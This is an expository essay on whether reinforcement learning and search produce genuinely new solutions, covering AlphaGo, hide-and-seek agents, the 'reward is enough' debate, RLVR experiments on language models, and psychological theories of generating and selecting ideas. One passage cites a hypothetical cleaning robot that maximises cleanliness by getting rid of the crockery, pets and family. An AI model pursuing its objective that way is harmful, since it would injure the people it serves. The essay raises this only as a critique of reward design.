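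Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through move a in position s. P is the probability that the network trained on human games gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose P is 0.4 for an obvious move and 0.0001 for a strange one. Once the search has tried the obvious move 3,999 times, its bonus has shrunk to equal that of the untried strange move. If the two moves otherwise looked equally good, the search would turn to the strange one and would keep returning to it if the results were strong. After searching, AlphaGo played the move it had visited most.

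The results came from a value network, which estimated who would win from the position reached, and from a quick simulated game played from there to the end. Silver and colleagues found that the version that weighted the two equally won at least 95 per cent of its games against the other versions they tried.

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program's 37th move in the second game had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. The essay *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* interprets this as the probability that a human would play the move, and infers that Q, the move's estimated value, must have been very high to overcome it. That fits the design, although the published probability does not show how much the value network and the simulated games each contributed. The position came up once, and a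 policy that drew its moves at random from these probabilities would have needed to face it 10,000 times on average to play the move, so sampling alone would almost certainly have missed it.

Move 37 was already among AlphaGo's options. With 36 stones played on a board of 361 points, it was one of roughly 325 places to put the next stone. AlphaGo discovered that the move was good, which persuaded Lee that the program was creative. In the fourth game, Lee found a 1 in 10,000 move of his own, move 78, and won. If AlphaGo neglected that move because of its low P, then using P to narrow the search made the search feasible but also led to the loss.

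Silver and colleagues also tried a different generator. They trained a copy of the human-imitating policy by policy gradient, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Without any search, the copy beat the original in more than 80 per cent of games, but the original worked better as the source of P. The researchers presume this is because people consider a diverse range of promising moves, whereas reward training concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, did better when it learned from the reward-trained player's games. So the best arrangement in 2016 generated moves by imitating people and evaluated positions against the objective.

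In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned without any human games and beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who would win, and DeepMind trained the probabilities to match the search's choices. Its designers still added random noise to the probabilities during training so that it would try unlikely moves. AlphaGo Zero differed from the earlier version in too many ways to tell how much the human games had helped, but a strong program could evidently do without them. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) looks back on move 37 as the sign that these techniques were ready for scientific problems.

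### Hide-and-seek

AlphaGo had a list of legal moves, but *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) studied agents whose useful actions would have been harder to list. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place. The hiders earned +1 at each step when all of them were out of the seekers' sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the opposite. A game lasted 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers could not move and nobody scored. Agents were penalised for straying far outside the play area, but they earned no reward for touching anything.

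The agents trained by playing against one another, and six strategies appeared in turn.

| Games played, approx. | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Running away and chasing |
| 25 million | Hiders | Building a shelter from boxes and locking it |
| 100 million | Seekers | Using a ramp to get over the wall |
| 110 million | Hiders | Moving the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them |
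| 380 million | Seekers | Climbing a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders | Locking every box before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected no new strategies to emerge after the ramps were locked. Riding a box, which they call surfing, works because an agent can move itself whether or not it is on the ground, and a box it has grabbed moves with it. "We were not expecting that to happen," Baker told Quanta Magazine. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says it did not know its environment supported some of these strategies.

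Roli and colleagues would not count surfing as a discovery, because the simulator's rules implied it from the start. But the people who wrote the rules had not seen it, and the agents learned to surf without a description of boxes as vehicles. Their earlier strategies probably helped them find it sooner, since the seekers were already used to climbing ramps.

The opponents also mattered, because each side kept setting the other new problems. The reward for seeking never changed, but once the hiders could build shelters, seekers could no longer earn it by running about. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the starting layouts less. The agents never learned to lock the ramps away when each update used a quarter of the usual amount of experience. Agents rewarded for visiting unfamiliar states, instead of for hiding or seeking, did less with the boxes as their description of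 the scene became more complete.

Agents trained on hide-and-seek did slightly better than agents starting from scratch on only three of five new tasks. They were slower to learn to build a shelter around a fixed object, even though they had practised building shelters. Baker and colleagues also doubted that agents could find a seventh strategy in this world, and they released its code so that others could build richer ones.

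### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) proposes that maximising reward in a rich environment is enough to produce most, if not all, of the abilities that make up intelligence. Slides from McGill University contrast this with the usual practice of giving each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. One example in the paper is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To do well, it would have to tell dirty dishes from clean ones, remember where things go and encourage young children to make less mess. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who states the goal does not have to list the abilities or plans needed to reach it.

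TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complains that it rests on repeated assertion instead of specific evidence. This complaint has some force, because reward may be enough for a learner with unlimited time and not nearly enough for one with a million attempts, and the hypothesis doesn't specify a limit on either. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to reducing every goal to a single number, which is a dispute more about how to state an objective than about where options come from.

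The longest reply is Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022). Glukhov argues that a robot rewarded for cleanliness might get rid of the crockery, the pets and the family. People would have to forbid this beforehand, because the robot can't be left to learn by trial and error that it must not kill. This is a serious problem with the objective, but the example also supports the view that reward learning can find options nobody listed, since removing the family is one.

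Glukhov's argument about invention is more to the point. Consider sending a message over a noisy line. The obvious safeguard is to repeat it N times, which cuts errors but costs more, so the sender wants the N that maximises

R(N) = −α · f^N − β · N

where f is roughly the chance of an error in one transmission and α and β set the costs of errors and of repetition. With invented values of α = 1,000, f = 0.1 and β = 1, R is −12 for two transmissions, −4 for three and −4.1 for four, so the sender settles on three. Block codes are far better. The mathematician Richard Hamming's best-known one adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error in the seven, where sending everything three times would take twelve. Adjusting N will never lead to it. Glukhov calls repetition an optimisation and the block code an invention, and he holds that no agent trained on a single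 reward could come up with the code.

Glukhov is right about an agent that can only adjust N. But an agent that can choose which seven-bit string stands for each of the 16 four-bit messages has 2^112 possible code books (about 5 × 10^33), and Hamming's code is one of them. The reward can still be few errors at low cost. Whether a learner would find Hamming's code depends on how it searches and how long that takes, and Glukhov does not prove that a learner could not find it.

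He also argues that optimising means picking whatever did best in the past, while an inventor imagines a future that no training data contains. He thinks AlphaGo differs only in degree from a set of matchboxes that learns a miniature game by tracking which moves win. But AlphaGo's search consists almost entirely of looking ahead, mostly through positions that nobody has ever played, and the matchboxes do not look ahead at all. His point is stronger outside board games, where nobody supplies exact rules for simulating the future.

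Glukhov's best evidence that good ideas can come from something other than reward is human inventors. He argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no gain, because the rest of society captures most of the benefit, and that one lifetime offers too few attempts to learn the odds. Innovators may also value the work itself, but Glukhov answers that if every such motive counts as reward, nobody can say what the innovator is maximising. This is a fair criticism of reward as an explanation of human behaviour, but it matters less for a machine whose designer has written the reward down.

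Some of this disagreement is about what to call the parts. Someone who believes that an optimiser needs a generator can find one in all these systems, either in the policy that draws moves at random or in the search that finds a strange one, but someone who believes that reward is enough can call that generator part of the optimiser. In hide-and-seek, one network chose the actions and another, used only in training, estimated how much reward would follow. These were two components with different roles, but both learned from the same reward. The reward also influenced the random draws, because the agents drew from probabilities that hundreds of millions of games had already shaped.

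## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new solutions

The hide-and-seek agents learned their tricks entirely by trial and error, whereas a language model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing before reinforcement learning begins. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so tokens are its primitive actions and its options are the solutions it could write out. Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does to those solutions. If it only makes the base model's good solutions more common, then the options came from imitating text, and reinforcement learning only selected among them. But optimising a fixed objective can also generate new options if it produces solutions that the base model could not reach.

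### From sampled answers to a changed policy

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems that a program can mark, such as mathematics questions with known answers or coding tasks with tests. The model writes several answers to each problem, with some randomness so that they differ. The program scores each right answer 1 and each wrong one 0. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, and the cycle repeats with new problems.

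Most of the experiments below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares each answer with the others in its group. The push on answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, each right one gets a push of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A lone success among eight gets +2.65, so rare successes count for more.

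If all eight answers to a problem fail, every reward equals the average, so the update from that problem is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

### Testing what was already within reach

To find out whether a trained model's solutions are new, researchers let the base model try the same problems many times. Their usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, start from a single problem q that the model solves with probability P(q) on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

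1 − (1 − P(q))^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems.

Which model scores higher can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, while the trained model solves one 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt, the trained model scores 45 per cent and the base model 5. With 14 attempts, the base model scores 51 per cent and the trained model 50, and with 256 the base model is almost certain to solve both problems. Wang and colleagues think something like this explains why training often raises pass@k at small k and lowers it at large k, because training moves the success rate towards 100 per cent on some problems and towards zero on others.

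A softmax policy gives every output a nonzero probability, so no number of failures can prove that a solution was impossible. If a model fails k times in a row, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/k, or 2.3 per cent after 128 failures.

A model is also more likely to find a right answer by luck when k is large. Many of these studies use problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Blind guessing would hit the right number at least once in 256 tries about 23 per cent of the time, and almost certainly in 8,192 tries. A model that gives more varied answers will get more problems right by accident, even though models don't guess blindly.

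### The base model catches up

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the reweighting view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*. They found that RLVR-trained models did better with few attempts but that base models caught up when given many, and concluded that current RLVR mainly helps a model find lines of reasoning it already had. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same crossover in two sizes of Qwen3, a family of openly available models. The table gives the percentage of 120 AIME problems that each version solved.

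| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, after RLVR | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 58.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, after RLVR | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 66.8 |

For the smaller model, one attempt after training is about as effective as four before it. This is a large practical gain, but it disappears by 256 attempts.

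Two models can solve the same number of problems but not the same ones. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore compared models question by question, on mathematics, science, logic, coding and factual recall. Most models had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question. The OLMo model had 256 and answered only mathematics questions. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

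| Trained model | Both versions solve | Only the trained version solves | Only the starting version solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v2, 1.5B | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron, 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

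Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses could not be due to chance. Phi-4's 16 gains and 23 losses could be, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand tries may solve it in one sample and not in the next.

However, ProRL also started with a model that solved 2,563 of the 3,404 questions, so there were more questions to lose than to gain. That model had already learned from the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. After ProRL's training, it no longer solved 7 per cent of the questions it had solved before, but it solved 6 per cent of the other 841.

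Training often made models reliable at problems they had previously solved only rarely. On a hard graph-colouring task, an earlier ProRL model answered 96 per cent of the questions correctly at the first attempt, compared with 12 per cent for its starting model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the ProRL model scored 28 per cent at the first attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but after 1,024 attempts the starting model was ahead, with 40 per cent to the ProRL model's 30.

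The losses can grow as training continues. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On an olympiad set, the model had gained 13 problems and lost 22 after 30 steps, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by the end.

Training also made the models' final answers less varied. For ProRL, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.5 to 65.4 per cent while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66. This fall is partly a result of the higher accuracy, since a model that always gives the one right answer has no variety. The difference in variety also complicates the comparison at large k. With 8,192 attempts at each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 28 and the earlier ProRL model 25. Some of that lead may have come from stray answers that happened to be right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge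 that checking only final answers can let bad reasoning through, and that even rare mistakes of this kind matter over thousands of attempts.

### Where the other solutions go

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided this problem by using a number puzzle called Countdown. The model must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The checker examines the whole expression, so a model cannot pass by guessing the final number, and a program can list every solution in advance. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) or as 4 × 9 − (5 + 7). Zhou and Li call the first number and operator, here "4 ×", an entrance. Their 150 test puzzles had 379 entrances that led to a solution.

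They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on these puzzles with PPO, another policy-gradient algorithm, and gave it 320 attempts at each test puzzle.

| Stage of training | Success at the first attempt | Puzzles solved within 256 attempts | Share of all solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
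| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Zhou and Li emphasise that the share of solutions found fell by two-thirds after step 50. But the fully trained model still found slightly more solutions than the base model, and it solved many more puzzles. Training first widened the range of solutions, then narrowed it. Some of the early widening was probably just the model learning the required answer format, since fewer than 3 per cent of the base model's outputs followed it.

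The narrowing could mean that the model had forgotten how to carry out the other solutions or that it had stopped starting them. The chance of solving a puzzle through entrance b is

P(enter b) × P(finish correctly, having entered b)

so Zhou and Li measured the second factor by writing the entrance for the model, as in "Let me try: 4 *". The fully trained model completed a solution through a chosen entrance 1.8 per cent of the time when it had no such help, and 21.2 per cent of the time when it did. Zhou and Li then looked at 28 entrances that the model had used at step 50 but never once in 320 attempts at step 275. Given the entrance, the later model finished 53 per cent of these solutions, about as many as the earlier one. It could still do them but had stopped thinking of them.

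An optimiser can therefore lose options as well as gain them. In the Creative Systems Framework, this is generative uninspiration caused by training, because valuable solutions remain in the space but the search no longer reaches them. The reward does not encourage the model to keep a second route to an answer, and any route it rarely tries will rarely be rewarded.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can also narrow the range of methods a model uses on ordinary word problems. In one problem, Henry bakes some cookies, drops five and has 110 left, and the model must work out how many he baked last year. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen base model worked backwards from the 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. After RLVR, it never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and it set up the same equation in 53 of them.

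Zhou and Li recovered some of the variety by combining the final model with the version from step 50. Blending some layers of the two models raised the share of solutions found from 11.1 to 15.2 per cent without lowering first-attempt accuracy. Drawing half the attempts from each model raised the share to 21.1 per cent, but first-attempt accuracy fell from 27.8 to 16.1 per cent.

Other kinds of training keep more variety from the start. Zhou and Li trained a three-billion-parameter model on written solutions, and it found 71 per cent of all solutions, compared with 27 per cent for a similar model trained by GRPO. The GRPO model was more accurate at the first attempt, though (43 per cent against 33). Showing the model eight solutions per puzzle instead of one raised the share it found from 47 to 77 per cent. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always narrow a model much. OLMo 3, a seven-billion-parameter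 model, went through supervised training and then training on preferences before RLVR. RLVR raised its success rate within 64 attempts from 78.4 to 82.8 per cent on six mathematics tests, and its opening calculations stayed nearly as varied as after the supervised stage.

### New solutions from practised steps

Mingjie Liu and colleagues, some of them at Nvidia, also made the case for new procedures in 2025, when they introduced ProRL. They argued that RLVR can lead a model to solutions that its base model cannot reach even with extensive sampling, if training lasts long enough and keeps exploring. Their method penalises the policy for moving too far from a reference copy of the model and periodically resets that copy, so that training can continue without the policy collapsing. The counts above come from ProRL models, so the claim is not true of them in general, but it does hold for some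 tasks. Wu and colleagues found that on three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 points, ProRL kept its lead over the base model up to the largest number of attempts they tested.

Wang and colleagues offer a simple account of how a problem could go from hopeless to solvable. A problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30 per cent of the time, has a success rate of

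0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

or one in about 400. If training raises each step to 70 per cent, the success rate becomes 0.7^5 ≈ 0.17, or one in six. The model never has to solve the five-step problem during training for this to happen.

Wang and colleagues tested this with invented systems of arithmetic. In one, based loosely on the Enigma machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and the model adds two triples of letters position by position, starting again at A after Z. Adding (A, C, Z) to (B, B, C) gives (B, D, B). They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single additions and tested them on problems with two to five additions. Of the problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained models solved 22.6 per cent at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60 per cent on these.

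Many of the solutions that Wang and colleagues call a new capability were probably rare beforehand, not absent. A model with the one-in-400 success rate from their own example would fail all 128 attempts 73 per cent of the time. The models could also already work through a problem in stages. The experiment does show that a model can come to solve problems it was never rewarded for solving, as long as it is rewarded for the steps. But after training, the Llama and Gemma models were worse at some single additions that they had previously done well.

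### Shortcuts in a known grammar

With most language models, nobody can be sure whether an apparently new method was already in the training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial grammar of 20 letters. Each letter can be replaced by one of up to three strings, and every replacement can be reversed. For example, if b can become dff, then dff can become b. Before reinforcement learning, the model saw only chains of single replacements chosen at random, some expanding a word and some contracting it.

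The model then had to shrink a long word to a single target letter, writing out every step, within 256 tokens. A solution that obeys the grammar just fits at level 1. It is one step too long at level 2, two at level 3, and so on up to level 5. Training used levels 1 to 3. The reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and ended in the right letter, whether or not the steps in between obeyed the grammar.

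The base model had 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level. It solved 10 problems at level 1, 3 at level 2, 1 at level 3 and none at levels 4 and 5. Since all 32,768 attempts at levels 4 and 5 failed, its average success rate on those two levels was probably below one in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts.

It did so by learning to skip steps. Suppose ae shrinks to c, and bc shrinks to a. The trained model would go from bae to a in one move, without writing down bc. It also learned to make two unrelated contractions at once. Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every move against the grammar and found that the model first got better at single contractions. From about the 5,000th round of training, it made more and more moves like the one from bae to a, and by about the 12,500th these outnumbered single contractions. It increasingly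 reused the shortcuts it had already found.

These shortcuts are macro-actions. Sartor and colleagues designed a procedure to find macro-actions for their treasure game, but nobody designed one to find these. Under a strict length limit, a shorter route can make an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable. The limit also explains part of the base model's failure, because the model lacked a way to compress its work. With more tokens, it might have solved some of the harder problems the long way.

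Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RLVR with rejection fine-tuning, which discards failed attempts and trains the model to imitate successful ones. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster than RLVR at first, then levelled off. The model still tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules of the grammar.

GRPO's use of failures can explain the difference. Suppose that n answers in a group of G succeed, and that a certain shortcut appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. GRPO then pushes the shortcut up or down roughly in proportion to

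k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, its rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so GRPO makes it less likely. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the successes, so it copies the shortcut along with the good moves. The two methods drew on much the same supply of candidates, but GRPO vetted them better and so ended up with more good new moves.

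The pretraining data also mattered. Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained two versions of the model on the same number of contractions, but scattered them in one version's data so that one contraction followed another less often. That version did not develop the shortcuts as the other did. Reinforcement learning could compress a chain of steps only if the base model already had some tendency to produce chains.

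A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a much larger model that had already trained on ordinary text. Abdulsalam and colleagues had it simplify logical circuits, and gave the logical operations meaningless names so that it could not just recall textbook rules. They first taught it to remove one operation at a time. At that stage it rarely solved problems over the length limit, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each problem. It also used a shortcut that training had never shown or required. In ordinary notation, the shortcut replaces "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, which is valid because Y exclusive-or Y is always false. The model applied it correctly in seven of the nine circuits where it was tested, so it had learned more than a list of specific strings.

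### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues dealt more directly with problems on which every attempt fails. They gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem and picked 20 problems that it rarely or never solved. They then trained the model to imitate a teacher's worked solutions to these problems before training it with ordinary GRPO. They ran this cycle three times.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, RLVR with the extra help raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while RLVR without it lowered pass@256 by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They also failed on 38 problems that the starting models could solve, leaving 350 unsolved in total. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, found that losses outnumbered gains.

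The size of this gain is uncertain. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems at the first attempt and 23 per cent within 256 attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that the base version of the same model solved 20 per cent at the first attempt. Differences in prompts or length limits may have lowered Cai's starting scores. If so, some of the improvement came from handling the test conditions better. The counts of unsolved problems also don't quite match the scores. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the scores imply 53 unsolved problems at the start, but the count is 86.

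Even if the whole gain is real, it cannot be attributed to the reward alone, because new solutions came in from outside at every round. The study is therefore evidence that a small supply of candidates from another source can restart reward learning, but it provides little evidence about which solutions reward learning could have produced without them.

### Borrowing a few tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked which of a trained model's choices account for its success. They generated each solution by sampling tokens from the base model, except where the two models' most likely next tokens differed. In those places, they used the trained model's most likely token.

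The trained model supplied only about 4 per cent of the tokens, yet first-attempt success on the 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0 per cent to 18.4 per cent. The fully trained model scored 19.3 per cent, so those tokens recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training.

The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start the same way recovered 35 per cent of the gain. Imitating the trained model's other habits did not work. It often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but a rule that inserted "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut the base model's success from 10.0 to 4.5 per cent. Most of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording, and the benefit depended on which change was made and where.

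Zhang and colleagues also tested whether RLVR merely makes the base model's most likely answers even more likely. They used a sampling method designed to draw whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so that an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On a set of 500 easier problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while RLVR raised it to 84.4 per cent. On the AIME, the sampling method brought no consistent gain, although it also left more answers unfinished. If RLVR is a kind of reweighting, it favours correct answers, which are often not the ones the base model was most likely to give.

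The small share of borrowed tokens does not prove that the base model could realistically have produced the solutions on its own. The combined answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, so 4 per cent is roughly 250 choices. If the base model had a 50 per cent chance of making each one, its chance of making them all would be about one in 10^75. Most of those choices probably did not affect the result, so different wording alone does not make an answer a new solution, but nobody has a precise way to decide which differences do.

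The combination also kept more variety than the trained model. With 256 attempts it solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model and 61.6 per cent for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model falls just short of significance. Picking one of the two models at random to write each whole answer did no better than the trained model alone, so the advantage came from combining them within an answer. This takes more computing because both models have to run at every token.

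### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is over how each study decides that the starting model cannot solve a problem. The table shows how many failed attempts each study required, and how high the model's success rate could still have been.

| Study | Failed attempts at a problem | Highest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 128 | 2.3% |
| Cai and colleagues | 256 | 1.2% |
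| Abdulsalam and colleagues | 1,024 | 0.3% |
| Wu and colleagues | Up to 16,384 | 0.02% |

A problem that Wang and colleagues would call newly solvable could easily count as already solvable for Wu and colleagues. None of the studies shows a solution's probability rising from zero, and none could, because a softmax gives every output some probability. RLVR therefore adds nothing new if "new" means previously impossible, but the grammar and circuit results are good evidence that it can add solutions that were previously too rare to turn up in practice.

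Whether reinforcement learning produces new solutions also depends on the task. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics, so many of the solutions to competition problems are already fairly likely outputs. In Wu's tests, new solutions made up 0.7 per cent of ProRL's successes in mathematics and 3.6 per cent on other tasks. The clearest gains come from artificial tasks that reward a method the base model's earlier training did little to encourage.

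The length of training does not by itself determine whether a model finds new solutions. The shortcuts in the grammar took thousands of rounds to appear, but on Countdown and the olympiad problems, models found fewer solutions with more training. The experiments with the largest gains all gave the model some way to earn rewards before it could solve the hardest problems. Wang and colleagues rewarded individual steps, Abdulsalam and colleagues mixed in easier levels, and Cai and colleagues provided worked examples. Training only on problems that the model always failed would have taught it nothing, however long the training lasted.

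Whether these results support a separate generator depends on what "separate" means. RLVR training always has two components, a model that writes answers and a program that marks them. The base model is also a source of options separate from the objective, because it learned to predict text rather than to earn the reward. All the gains here depended on the base model, since a model that began by writing random tokens would almost never produce an answer worth rewarding. But in the grammar, the useful shortcuts became common only after the reward had changed the generator, so keeping the generator independent throughout would have prevented the discovery. The losses of variety, however, are a reason to keep an earlier or less specialised model available as a second source of candidates.

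Nearly all the evidence comes from openly available models with one to 14 billion parameters, and the grammar model was far smaller, so it is hard to infer what happens in frontier systems. In Wu's counts, the 14-billion-parameter models lost fewer solutions than the small ones but also gained fewer. Zhou and Li found that the variety of opening calculations fell by 30 per cent in a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 41 per cent in one twice the size. Larger models may start with better steps to combine, and their developers can afford to train them for longer on a wider range of tasks. To test whether that produces new solutions, researchers would need to sample the same system before and after reinforcement learning, and know enough about its training text to rule out copying. Outsiders can rarely do either with a commercial model.

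## Theories that separate generating from selecting, and the evidence from people

Philosophers and psychologists have long proposed that people invent in two steps, with one process generating ideas and another selecting the good ones. They disagree about what carries out each step and how far the selection criteria may guide generation. The second disagreement matters because a generator closely guided by the objective is hardly independent of it.

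### Chance, then choice

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, borrowed the idea of separate generation and selection from Darwin. In 1880 he wrote that new conceptions start as "random images, fancies, accidental out-births of spontaneous variation" in an unstable brain. In his account, they arise as blindly as mutations, and the environment outside the thinker's head then preserves some and destroys the rest, as it does with new forms of animal.

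Doyle (2013), in *The Two-Stage Model to the Problem of Free Will*, finds a version in James's 1884 lecture *The Dilemma of Determinism* in which both steps happen in the mind. Ideas arise by chance, and a person's reasons, motives and feelings then decide among them. Much of this division is Doyle's own. In the passage he quotes, James defends the view that any one of several things may happen, but does not limit chance to the supply of ideas. Doyle wants the division in order to preserve free will. In his view, people would not be responsible for their decisions if chance made them, but if chance played no part, the past would have settled every decision before they were born.

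Doyle's simplest example is the bacterium *E. coli*. When its flagella, the threads that drive it, turn one way, it swims forward. When they turn the other way, it tumbles and ends up facing a random direction. If its sensors detect more food ahead, it carries on, and if not, it tumbles again. If a quarter of all directions led towards food, it would need four tumbles on average to find one. The food affects when the bacterium tumbles but not which way it ends up facing.

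In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett sketched a model of human decisions in which the generator produces considerations rather than actions, partly by chance. Someone weighing up a job offer, for example, might or might not think of the commute. She discards the considerations that seem irrelevant and reasons from the rest, so she selects using her own judgement. Dennett did not endorse the model, according to Doyle, because he could not imagine where in the brain a quantum event would occur at just the right moment to help. But an inventor doesn't need physically real chance, since the thought of the commute could be triggered just as well by pseudo-random numbers, which a computer calculates from a formula.

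### Blind but not always random

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell claimed that all creative thought, and every other gain in knowledge, depends on blind variation and selective retention. Much of the selection could happen in "thought trials", in which a person tests an idea against what she knows of the world. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thoughts as Acts of Free Will*, stresses that Campbell did not equate "blind" with "random". One of Campbell's examples was a radar beam, which sweeps the sky in a strict order regardless of where the aircraft are. Going through the 20-step plans on the grid in order would be blind in the same way.

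Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, gave computer science a version of this idea called generate-and-test. In their account, giving a program a problem means giving it a generator of possible solutions and a test that identifies actual ones. They wanted the generator to be as sighted as possible, meaning that it uses knowledge of the problem to avoid generating hopeless candidates. This matters because the number of candidates multiplies as solutions get longer, as it does on the grid.

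BACON, a program that Simon helped to design, shows how far a generator's search can be guided. It rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion by looking for a combination of each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to orbit the sun (P) that was the same for every planet. The table shows three candidates, with distances in multiples of the earth's and times in years.

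| Candidate | Earth | Mars | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D/P | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Simonton counts this search as substantially blind because BACON moved from simple formulas to complex ones, and nobody can know beforehand how complex the right one will be. But BACON, which wasn't given the law, also used each failed test to help produce the next candidate. D and P rise together, so it divided D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplied the two and got D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplied those and got D³/P², which is constant, as Kepler's third law states.

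### How blind do ideas have to be?

Campbell's critics, among them the psychologist Robert Sternberg and the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner, object that human ideas are guided rather than blind. Plenty of everyday evidence supports them. Simonton himself remarks that theoretical physicists disregard any hypothesis that would break the second law of thermodynamics. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, observe that a chess master has options a beginner lacks, and may not consider some that a beginner would.

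Simonton replies that blindness comes in degrees. He gives each idea three numbers from 0 to 1. The first, p, is the probability that the thinker will come up with it. The second, u, is the probability that it will prove useful, and the third, v, measures how much she knows about its usefulness before trying it. From these he defines

sightedness = p × u × v

creativity = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

A fully sighted idea comes to mind at once because the thinker knows it will work. Blindness is 1 minus sightedness, so a creative idea is improbable, useful and surprising.

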